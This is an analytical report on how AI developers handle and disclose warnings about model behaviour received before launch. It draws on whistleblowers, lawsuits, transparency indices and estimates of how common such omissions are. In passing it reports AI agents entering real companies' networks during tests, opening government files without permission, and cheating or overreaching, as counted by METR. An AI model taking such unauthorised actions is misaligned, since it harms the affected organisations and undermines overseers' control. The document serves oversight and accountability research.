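In May, a Gemini model entered the networks of three companies during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular, which told Google in late July. Google says it informed the three companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. It did not disclose the incident publicly until Friday 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

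About seven weeks had passed, and Google did not attribute the delay to an investigation. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. Google had decided against publishing, whereas a developer that is still investigating may intend to publish later. The public might never have heard of the incidents if the Journal had not asked.

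This also makes it very unlikely that any Gemini model card from those weeks mentions the incidents. Google probably would not have published what it thought the public did not need to know. If a model card had already disclosed the incidents, Google would also have had nothing left to confirm in September.

Google defended the decision by saying that Gemini had done no damage. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that in all three instances "the model stopped". The company compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find a weakness and report it to the affected organisation.

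The bug bounty comparison fits how Google treated the three companies. It fits less well otherwise, because organisations that run bug bounties invite people to look for weaknesses and usually limit what they may do. The comparison also covers only what the three companies learned, which was that their systems had weaknesses. Google also learned that Gemini, in a test, might enter a real company's network before identifying the company as real. That was relevant to Gemini's customers, but a private message to three businesses did not reach them.

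In another defence, Irregular told CNBC that this was "the same issue that was already reported" and not "a materially separate incident", according to TechRadar. Irregular is probably right about the cause. Anthropic and Google may have used the same exercise, since each had an incident in which the invented target shared its name with a real company. Neither has identified the company.

Models can respond differently to the same mistake, as Anthropic's three models did. After 30 July the public knew that Opus 4.7 had kept going and that a newer Claude model had stopped. The public could not have known what Gemini had done, or that it had been involved at all. Gemini's behaviour was fairly reassuring by Google's account, so publishing it would have done the company only modest harm. Perhaps Google held back because it expected people to remember the headline and not the detail.

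Whether this counts as an undisclosed warning about a particular launch depends on which model was tested. Gulf News reports that Google and Irregular have not named the version. If it was an older one, a newer Gemini might behave differently. Microsoft could have said the same about Sydney's "earlier models", but the fault reappeared in the product. If Google had found that its newer models stopped sooner, or never went in, their model cards should have included that result.

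Google's silence was more deliberate than Anthropic's, but less closely tied to any one launch. Google had nearly two months to mention the breaches somewhere and chose not to, while Anthropic omitted them from one specific document at a time when it had good reasons to wait.

### OpenAI, the Medicare files and Astra

OpenAI's handling of the attack on Hugging Face leaves little to argue about here. According to its technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. (An agent is a model with tools that let it act over many steps.)

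Disclosure took much longer in the Medicare case. The agent opened the files on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September and told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after finding out. Anthropic started notifying victims three days after it had identified its incidents.

An unfinished investigation might explain why the launch documents would leave the incident out. OpenAI had to reconstruct what an agent had done about two months earlier, perhaps from a very large volume of logs, and that could easily have taken weeks. A developer can also reasonably keep quiet in public while it warns the people affected, but that can't be the reason here, because OpenAI had not yet told the Australian government when Astra's rollout began.

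OpenAI probably left the incident out of the Astra documents, since it would have been strange to disclose it publicly a week before telling the government concerned. This is an inference from the dates, and any mention of the incident in those documents would disprove it.

The more important question is which model the agent was using. The incident happened 77 days before Astra's rollout began, so the agent could have been running on an early version of Astra or on an older model. If it was Astra, this would be the clearest undisclosed warning of 2026, because OpenAI would have launched the model knowing that it had acted on a government's files without permission, and told readers only later. If it was an older model, the incident would still be serious for the government, but it would be much weaker evidence about Astra, and OpenAI would mainly have owed readers an assurance that it had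 tested Astra for the same behaviour.

### Models that never launch

On 20 July OpenAI also described earlier incidents with an internal model that it had built for long tasks. A model like this is a problem for any disclosure system based on launches. While the company uses it only internally, it has no system card or release note, so there is no public document that a warning could be missing from. If a related model later goes on sale, its card will normally cover only the version that customers get. Anthropic's internal test model raises the same problem.

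A report published on a fixed schedule would suit these incidents better, since a developer couldn't leave one out simply because the model involved has no system card of its own. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that cover all its models at once, and it said in August that the next one would include more about its work on cybersecurity defences. An incident that bears on the model being launched would still need to be mentioned in that model's system card.

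Outside testers can also publish incidents, as AISI did on 4 August when it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so an overlooked open connection could not explain the incident. Meta disclosed its incident the next day, roughly a week after Irregular warned the developers, and Anthropic took about as long.

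Anthropic now asks outside testers who work with less restricted versions of its unreleased models to watch each cyber test as it runs, stop it if the model leaves the permitted area, and alert a person. It has adopted the same rules internally. If the monitoring works, developers should learn of such incidents much sooner, and will rarely be able to say, as Anthropic could about Sonnet 5, that they launched a model without knowing what had happened in its tests. Anthropic's published list of practices sets no deadline for telling the victims or the public.

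## How internal warnings become public afterwards

Developers rarely face a deadline for telling the public about a warning they received before launch. The public learns of the warning if the company publishes it, an employee talks, a lawsuit reveals it, or somebody finds an old trace of it online. That can take from a few days to several years.

| Warning | Launch | Disclosure | Delay | Route |
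|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's goblins | 23 April 2026 | 29 April 2026 | 6 days | Public prompt, then OpenAI's own account |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 | 7 days | Postmortem |
| Gupta's complaint about Sydney | 7 February 2023 | 20 February 2023 | 13 days | Forum thread |
| Employees' criticism of Google's Bard | March 2023 | April 2023 | About a month | Leak to the press |
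| Fuller account of the GPT-4o objection | 25 April 2025 | November 2025 | About 7 months | Press interviews |
| Deployment Safety Board bypass | 7 February 2023 | 4 June 2024 | About 16 months | Named whistleblower |
| The same bypass, under oath | 7 February 2023 | May 2026 | About 39 months | Court testimony |

A month after Google launched Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, Bloomberg reported that employees had harshly criticised it in internal messages before the launch. The date given for the bypass is that of the New York Times article in which Kokotajlo described it. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later cited the article in a letter to Altman.

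Outsiders learned about the faults much sooner than they learned who inside the company had known. Once Sydney was notorious, people had a name to search for, and they found Gupta's thread within two weeks. The claim that a review body had also received reports of Bing's odd behaviour took well over a year to become public and had to come from someone who had worked at OpenAI. With GPT-4o, a vague version of the objection became public in a week and a more specific one in seven months.

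The delays in the table probably make disclosure look quicker than it is. The table counts from launch, but the bypass happened before that, in 2022. The table also omits warnings that have not yet become public. If a warning about a 2026 model takes three years to surface, it cannot be added until 2029.

### The developer's own account

A postmortem is good evidence that a warning existed, because a company has little reason to invent a complaint against itself, but it is much weaker evidence of how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that nobody had "explicitly flagged" sycophancy in hands-on testing. That claim covers every conversation its testers had, so an outsider could check it only by reading their messages.

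The developer also decides whether to write a postmortem. It is most likely to write one after fixing a failure that users noticed, so published postmortems tend to be about solved problems. A company that quietly fixes a fault in the next update has no reason to explain who complained about the previous one. OpenAI, for example, explained the goblins only after people found the ban on them.

### Leaks to the press

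A leak can provide details that a postmortem leaves vague, particularly if the reporter has seen internal messages written before the launch. Bloomberg's report on Bard drew on such messages, while the Times relied mostly on later interviews for its account of the objection to GPT-4o.

Sources choose what to reveal, and people who lost an internal argument have more reason to talk than those who won. A manager who overruled testers for a sensible reason will seldom contact a journalist to explain it. Companies sometimes counter this imbalance by approving interviews, as OpenAI did for some of the Times's interviews, but an employee speaking with the company's permission is unlikely to be frank about its mistakes. Readers usually can't weigh these motives because they don't know who the sources are.

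Reporters also concentrate on famous companies. Few other developers are likely to attract as much effort as the Times put into OpenAI.

### Named whistleblowers

When whistleblowers give their names, readers can ask what jobs they held and whether they saw the events themselves. Kokotajlo said he had only been told about the bypass, so readers know that his account is weaker evidence than first-hand testimony.

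Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI freely because he had refused to sign its standard papers for departing employees, which included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to say anything negative about the company. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. In the Times article, which the NZ Herald also carried, Kokotajlo said his was worth roughly $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

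Vox exposed the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it. The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, and nobody can know how many warnings it prevented, if any.

Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the agreements. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. He also told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he would lose money if the lawsuit he was supporting succeeded. He had interests on both sides, and his declaration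 alone doesn't establish what Altman knew.

Dropping the non-disparagement clause removed only some of the pressure on OpenAI's employees to stay silent, because they had also signed confidentiality agreements. An employee bound only by confidentiality may call the company reckless, but can't safely describe the unpublished test that led them to think so.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind protested such restrictions in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to tolerate open criticism and let employees report safety concerns anonymously. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline, which might help a warning reach management but would not make it public.

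The signatories gave few examples. Platformer suggested that the agreements might be the reason, though some signatories may have had little to tell. The letter fits both explanations equally well. Kokotajlo's claim about India also seemed poorly supported in 2024 and has gained support since, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the other claims for lack of detail.

Speaking up inside the company can also be risky. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can be sure who is right, and some of those colleagues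 may now hesitate to object to a launch.

Legal protection was still patchy in late 2026. California's SB 53 has protected "covered employees" since January, but Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law covers safety disclosures only where the risk exceeds 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if the company broke no law. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), after its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to hurry it through in September. That month, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe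 or illegal development practices* (2026) reports, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report such practices, with the option of anonymity.

These protections would not have helped GPT-4o's testers much. Excessive praise falls far short of California's threshold, and a tester who could say only that the model felt off would have struggled to describe a substantial and specific danger. Someone who reported to an official would have better protection in New York or under the federal bill, but the official might never publish the report.

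### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

A court can compel people to answer questions and hand over private records, even in a case that has little to do with how a model behaved. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland on 28 April 2026. The legal question was whether Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken the company's founding agreement by turning a nonprofit into a for-profit business. Musk said he had given $38 million for the safe development of AI. His lawyers could therefore present safety lapses as signs that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose.

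On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. The jury therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had skipped a safety review. By then the public had seen pages from Brockman's diary and text messages between Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

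In a video deposition, Murati also said Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Her testimony is strong evidence of what Altman said, since she heard it herself and testified under threat of perjury, but it is not evidence that the model misbehaved or that anyone had warned it would.

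Musk's side had a commercial reason to make OpenAI look careless. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* notes that he owned a rival developer, xAI, and could benefit from a verdict that hindered OpenAI's business. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge. When Savitt asked him about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He may have been joking, but the reply was odd for someone accusing a developer of neglecting safety.

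An expert's honest answer to a hypothetical question can leave a false impression of what happened. Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert on how nonprofits should run. One of the lawyers, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra makes clear that he was judging facts Molo hoped to prove. A careless summary could easily present his answer as expert testimony that OpenAI had skipped the review.

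Murati's deposition is much better evidence on that point, if it concerns the same model. A message the legal department wrote at the time would be better still. Campbell's testimony about India is somewhat more credible because she conceded that the model there posed no huge risk, which did not help the side that called her. But she, Hilton and Kokotajlo had all joined the same brief in the case a year earlier, which is another reason not to treat their accounts of the bypass as independent.

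The lawyers also decided which faults the jury heard about. During Musk's first days of testimony, nobody brought up the racist posts or sexual images that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced. Axios suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft might be saving the subject for later, or avoiding it because the law on chatbots' behaviour is unclear. Both companies also sell chatbots, so they would have had reason to be careful about asking a court to judge one.

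### Lawsuits over harm to users

The suits against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users are more likely to produce test records because they concern the model's behaviour. But their best-known claims, such as Florida's charge that OpenAI suppressed warnings, are so far only allegations. A plaintiff can make such a claim before seeing any of the company's files, and it becomes stronger evidence only when somebody produces the warning.

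A complaint may also rest on press reports. If a state's lawsuit merely repeated a Times story about the testers' Slack channel, it would add no independent evidence. A tester's sworn account would be new evidence, particularly if OpenAI's lawyers had a chance to challenge it.

Even after OpenAI hands over its records, the public may have to wait to see them. Judges in American lawsuits commonly approve confidentiality orders, which let each side mark documents that the other may use in the case but not publish. These orders can properly protect the private conversations of someone who died or the details of an unreleased model, but they can also keep an embarrassing test result secret until someone files it publicly or shows it at trial. If the parties settle first, the plaintiff's lawyers may know what the company was told before launch but be unable to disclose it.

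The records that become public will be a biased sample. An injured user's lawyer looks for messages that predicted the injury and has little use for a dozen others that predicted problems that never occurred. The company's lawyers have a reason to disclose those false alarms, but only if the case goes far enough.

### Public traces

Old posts and public files are free of the hindsight that can colour later testimony. Gupta complained to the forum before anyone knew that Sydney would become a scandal, and Schmidt found the complaint without any employee having to break an agreement.

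The developer may still control the website, and Microsoft's forum is no longer online. A trace also rarely shows who inside the company read it.

A company with millions of customers receives complaints about nearly everything, so someone who searches them after a scandal will probably find one that seems to predict it. The match is stronger evidence when the details are specific. Gupta's post is strong evidence because it includes a code name and quoted insults. A post saying only that a Microsoft chatbot had been rude would have been very weak evidence.

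### Warnings that probably never surface

All these routes depend on somebody having a reason to investigate or talk. Users had noticed Sydney's insults and GPT-4o's flattery before anyone asked who had known. Many faults are harder to see. Testers might find, for example, that a model has become slightly more willing to agree with a wrong guess about a medicine. Each user sees one plausible answer and has nothing to compare it with, so those who are harmed may never connect the harm with the model. If they don't, there is no scandal for the company to explain and nobody sues.

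Disclosure is even less likely if few people leave the company. Most of the named witnesses in the cases above had left OpenAI before they spoke. Employees who stay have a salary and colleagues to lose, and they may reasonably believe they can do more good inside. A small developer with a stable staff and no lawsuits could therefore have a spotless public record whether it had ignored several accurate warnings or none.

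Congressional investigators might uncover some of these cases, since they can demand records even when no customer has been injured. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and signalled that they would examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But if investigators ask only about incidents that have already made the news, they will miss less noticeable faults that testers reported only to their managers.

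## How common undisclosed warnings are

A limited search in late 2026 found no study that had tried to measure how often developers launch a model without disclosing a warning they had received about its behaviour. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively, but it treats this as a general weakness of model cards and does not count cases.

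In principle, one could still make a rough estimate from the number of launches, the number of confirmed cases, and the chance that an existing warning becomes public within a stated period (the detection probability). One can count only the confirmed cases with any confidence, and even that count depends on how strictly one reads the four conditions for an undisclosed warning.

### Counting launches and cases

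Suppose the count covers every major launch by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI between January 2023 and October 2026, where a major launch means the announcement of a new model, a new product or a major update. This excludes models used only inside the company, which can also misbehave. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what developers should say about those models.

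The rate of undisclosed warnings depends heavily on whether updates are counted. Counting only launches with system cards excludes the best-documented case, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If updates are counted, the total has to include all those that caused no trouble. It would be easy to count the GPT-4o update and forget the others, which would make the rate look too high.

There is no existing list of launches under this rule, so the total, L, is an assumption. If L is 60, each developer averaged about 2.6 launches a year. That is probably too low if updates count, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o alone in about a year. If L is 120, the average is about five a year.

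K is the number of confirmed cases among the launches in the table. On the strict reading, a case counts only if the warning concerned the version that launched, it reached people involved in the launch, the developer published nothing about it at the time, and a later source documents all of this directly. The loose reading also includes cases that meet a condition only narrowly or in part.

| Launch | Strict | Loose | Main weakness |
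|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | The testers' objection was vague |
| Microsoft's new Bing, February 2023 | No | Yes | The complaint reached only a support desk and may concern an earlier model |
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | No | Yes | Google may have disclosed part of what employees criticised |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | No | Yes | The ban on goblins was public in the Codex prompt |
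| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | No | Unresolved | The internal test model may have been unrelated |
| A Gemini model, 2026 | No | Unresolved | Google has not named the version that broke into three companies |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No | Unresolved | An older model may have opened the Medicare files |

K is 1 on the strict reading and 4 on the loose one. The loose count could rise to 7 if all three unresolved cases turn out to involve undisclosed warnings.

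A longer list of whistleblower cases adds little. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, 6 with named insiders and 16 with anonymous ones. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes 11 of the 22, and none clearly meets the four conditions. Several concern contracts, company policy or the treatment of staff. The closest is Shane Jones's complaint that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures, but that product was already on the market. In another case, insiders said OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released, which would make faults easier to miss, but they didn't report a particular fault.

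### From known cases to an estimate

If N launches carried an undisclosed warning, and each warning had a chance d of surfacing, about d × N of them would have surfaced by now. That number is K, so N is roughly K / d. Dividing by the number of launches gives the share:

estimated share = K / (d × L)

If 4 cases are known among 60 launches and half of all such warnings surface (d = 0.5), the estimated share of launches with an undisclosed warning is 4 / (0.5 × 60), or 13 per cent. If only a tenth surface (d = 0.1), it is 4 / (0.1 × 60), or 67 per cent. The two estimates use the same evidence and differ only in the guess about d.

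With the strict, loose and highest counts of cases, and both assumed totals, the estimates are as follows:

| Cases (K) | Launches (L) | Every warning surfaces | Half surface | A tenth surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 8% |
| 1 | 60 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 4 | 120 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 33% |
| 4 | 60 | 6.7% | 13% | 67% |
| 7 | 120 | 5.8% | 12% | 58% |
| 7 | 60 | 12% | 23% | Impossible (117%) |

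If 7 of 60 launches have known warnings, the detection probability is unlikely to be much below 12 per cent, because a lower value would put the estimated share of launches with warnings above 100 per cent. The counts don't limit the probability in any other way.

The estimate is also based on only four cases. Even if we knew that L was 60 and d was one half, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 32 per cent, solely because chance affects which warnings surface.

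A single value of d also hides differences between faults. Suppose 40 launches had undisclosed warnings, 10 about glaring faults and 30 about subtle ones. If 40 per cent of the warnings about glaring faults surface and none of the others do, the public learns of 4 launches, and the overall detection probability is 10 per cent. But somebody who could study only the glaring faults would use 40 per cent and conclude that there were 10 such launches in all, missing the 30 with warnings about subtle faults.

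*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, which allows a count without an assumed total, though of products rather than launches. On the loose reading, at least three of them have had an undisclosed warning that later surfaced: ChatGPT, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini, which was called Bard in 2023. That is 10 per cent of the products, but each has gone through many launches, so the share of launches must be lower. The index is also weighted towards famous products, which reporters watch closely.

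### Recent launches

A warning about a 2023 model has had more than three years to become public, far longer than a warning about a model launched last month. Comparing known cases by launch date can therefore make developers appear to improve when they have not.

Undisclosed warnings can appear to be getting rarer simply because recent ones have had less time to surface. Suppose there were 30 launches in 2023 and 2024 and another 30 in 2025 and 2026, and undisclosed warnings have surfaced for three of the older launches and one of the recent ones. The known share has fallen from 10 per cent to about 3. But if 40 per cent of the older cases have surfaced and only 10 per cent of the recent ones, the estimated share rises from 25 per cent to 33.

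The real cases are too few to show any trend. On the loose reading, two date from 2023, none from 2024, one from 2025 and one from 2026, and all three unresolved cases are from 2026. The chance of detection may also be rising. AIWI's 16 anonymous cases all fall within about a year, while its six named ones are spread over a much longer period. Insiders may have become more willing to talk to journalists, or AIWI may have searched the latest year more thoroughly.

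A fairer comparison would give every launch the same amount of time for warnings to surface. It could include only launches at least a year old and count the warnings that surfaced within that first year. Bing, Bard and GPT-4o would qualify now, but GPT-5.5 would not qualify until April 2027. But this would exclude the newest models, which readers probably care about most, and any warning that takes more than a year to surface.

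### Estimating the missing cases from two sources

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. The same method could estimate undisclosed warnings from two lists of cases, provided that different people compiled them independently:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of cases on the two lists, and m is the number on both. Suppose reporters find 12 cases and lawyers find 10, with 6 in common. The lawyers found half of the reporters' cases, so they probably found about half of all cases. Since they found 10, the total should be about 20. Together the two groups found 16, which leaves about 4 that neither found.

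This method works only if the cases reporters find are no more likely than others to reach the lawyers. In practice, both groups are drawn to scandals. Suppose 40 cases exist, 10 notorious and 30 obscure, and each group independently finds 80 per cent of the notorious cases and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. Each group then has 11 cases, and they can expect to share 6.4 notorious ones and 0.3 obscure ones, or 6.7 in total. The formula gives 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18, less than half the true number. The lists overlap heavily because the same cases were easy for both groups to find, but under the formula a large overlap implies that few cases are left to find.

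Splitting the cases into notorious and obscure would fix the example only in theory. With an expected overlap of 0.3 obscure cases, the actual overlap would usually be zero, and the formula would then divide by zero.

For AI cases, the estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high, because lawyers read the newspapers and sometimes base complaints on what they read, which increases the overlap between the lists. The estimate would be too high if reporters lost interest in anything already in court, because the lists would then overlap too little.

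There are too few real cases for this method to give a reliable estimate. Developers' own accounts have revealed two of the loosely counted warnings, about GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, and insiders speaking to the press have revealed two, about Bard and GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o is on both lists, so the estimated total is 2 × 2 / 1, or 4. The known total is also 4, including a warning about Bing that came to light through a forum post, but this match doesn't show that every undisclosed warning has been found. If the Times had not investigated GPT-4o, the overlap would have been zero and there would have been no estimate. The lists were also not independent, because the Times began with an update that OpenAI had already made famous by withdrawing it.

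### What the transparency indices measure

Two large studies have recorded what AI companies publish, and it is tempting to read their low scores as a measure of concealment.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, but had to gather public information themselves for six of them, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies could then respond to their scores. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

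The average fell partly because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added new companies. Among companies they had scored before, Google's score fell by only 6 points and Anthropic's by 5, but OpenAI's fell by 14 and Meta's by 29.

For undisclosed warnings, the indicators' coverage matters more than the average score. Thirty-four indicators concern how the model is made, including its training data and its use of electricity and water. Others are more relevant, such as whether a developer tested for risks before releasing a model and published the results with it. But none covers whether staff saw a fault before launch that the company left out of its public documentation. A company could therefore score 100 despite having ignored a tester, or lose many points for not disclosing its electricity use while being frank about its model's faults.

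Staufer and colleagues recorded more detail about safety. They chose 30 agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information about each in public documents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The 240 safety entries made up 18 per cent of the total but 59 per cent of the gaps, with 135 empty. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents.

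The researchers wrote "None found" when they saw no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist. When a safety entry is empty, the developer may never have run the test, or may have run it and found nothing wrong. It may also have relied on documents about the underlying model, which the researchers excluded from their entries, or it may have withheld a known fault. Readers can't tell from the index which of these happened.

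HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, comes a little closer to a withheld result. Staufer and colleagues report that an outside firm, PacketLabs, tested its security, but that HubSpot provides no method or results. The tests must have produced findings, but the public can't see them and so can't tell whether they included a serious weakness.

Full documentation does not prove that a developer is candid either. OpenAI publishes a system card specifically for ChatGPT's agent, which most developers in the index do not do for their agents, yet two of the four loosely counted cases are OpenAI's. OpenAI may withhold more than its competitors, but it is equally possible that its omissions are more likely to be detected because it has hundreds of millions of users, many former employees and a habit of writing postmortems.

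### What staff have said

No published survey seems to give a percentage for how common undisclosed warnings are. The people who know most about these warnings work at the companies, so a well-designed survey of them could help a great deal.

AIWI and Coventry University have prepared an anonymous survey for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. It asks which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle reports. AIWI includes trivial questions that only someone inside the industry could answer, to exclude outsiders. The survey was still open in June 2026, and AIWI does not appear to have published results.

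Even good results would be hard to convert into a share of launches with undisclosed warnings. People with a grievance are probably more likely to take part. Thirty employees might describe the same ignored complaint, and the researchers could not always tell, because employees may leave out their employer's name. A concern might also be unrelated to a particular model's behaviour.

Earlier research has the same limits. The AI firm Gladstone collected private worries from employees of several AI companies for a report that TIME covered in March 2024. One employee described what the report called a "lax approach to safety". Gladstone did not sample staff in a way that could show how many were worried. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes engineers who recognise ethical risks but find that workplace culture prevents them from acting.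 The researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

The companies could supply better numbers from their own records of staff complaints. But according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign post, no major AI company published figures on what happened to the reports it received. The same post says that three-quarters of American financial whistleblowers who won awards from the regulator had first raised the matter with their employer. Award winners are hardly typical, but AIWI reasonably expects staff at AI companies to raise concerns internally first too. If so, most warnings are first made inside the companies, where outsiders can't count them.

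### A partial look at internal records

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR was assessing whether AI agents could start operating inside a company without permission, so it did not compare internal complaints with launch documents.

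*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article on METR's findings, reports 44 incidents of agents cheating or overreaching. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 24 of these came from developers' public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Most of the other 18 presumably came from METR's own tests.

The figure of 2 in 26, about 8 per cent, is not a reliable estimate of the proportion of incidents that developers kept private, because the companies decided what to share. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

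The public incidents also show why developers shouldn't be ranked by their known faults. Twenty-one of the 24 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from a post by OpenAI, and none from Google or Meta, whose agents have probably misbehaved too. Anthropic provides most of the examples largely because it publishes the most. A count of undisclosed warnings would similarly over-represent companies whose faults become public.

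METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes the compromises behind this access. Each company could leave the exercise silently until it approved the use of its unpublished information. Companies could also remove details, and METR mentioned removals only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These terms were sensible for a first attempt, but because the companies had partly selected the report's contents, a researcher could not use it to estimate how much companies withhold.

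Later in the year, after the attack on Hugging Face, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days working inside OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The visit concerned a single incident, and counting ignored warnings across several years of launches would take much longer.

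### Medicine's complete record

Researchers have measured similar omissions in published research on antidepressants. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues searched medical journals for the results of 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review, summarises their findings.

Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA regarded as positive. They left out 22 of the 36 that it considered negative or questionable, and 11 of the 14 they did publish conveyed a positive result. A doctor who read every published trial would therefore have seen positive results in 48 of 51 (94 per cent), whereas the FDA regarded only 51 per cent of all the trials as positive. The published trials also made the drugs' benefit look 32 per cent larger.

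The study succeeded because it started with a list of trials that did not depend on their results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains that drug companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use for FDA approval, so the regulator has a record even of trials that fail. Researchers studying undisclosed AI warnings have no such list and have to guess how many there are from the few that have become public.

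A complete record also lets researchers track change over time. The same paper adds 31 trials of newer drugs to Turner's 74. Subtracting the old figures from the new totals suggests that companies published about 11 of 16 unfavourable newer trials, compared with 14 of 36 older ones. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) compared newer and older trials directly in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. Nobody can yet make a similar comparison of AI launches before and after OpenAI promised to publish known limitations.

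The antidepressant figure of 22 out of 36, or about 61 per cent, is not a reliable estimate of how much bad news AI developers hide. The organisers of a drug trial set its question in advance, and the FDA can judge whether the answer was favourable. A tester who thinks a chatbot's tone is slightly off isn't answering a question set in advance, and two reasonable people could disagree about whether the remark was a negative result. The rate also varied between antidepressants. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67 per cent for bupropion. AI developers may differ from one another just as much.

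The comparison with drug trials holds in one respect. Eleven of the unfavourable trials were published in journals in a way that made them look favourable, so checking only whether a result had been published would have missed them. The phrase "more proactive" in the GPT-4o release note raises a similar problem, because anyone comparing complaints with launch documents must decide whether such wording counts as disclosure.

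AI companies have no equivalent of the FDA's files. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to log incidents systematically. That would help, but a log of agents that broke out of their test environments would probably omit a designer's remark that a model flattered people.

### Famous failures and ordinary critics

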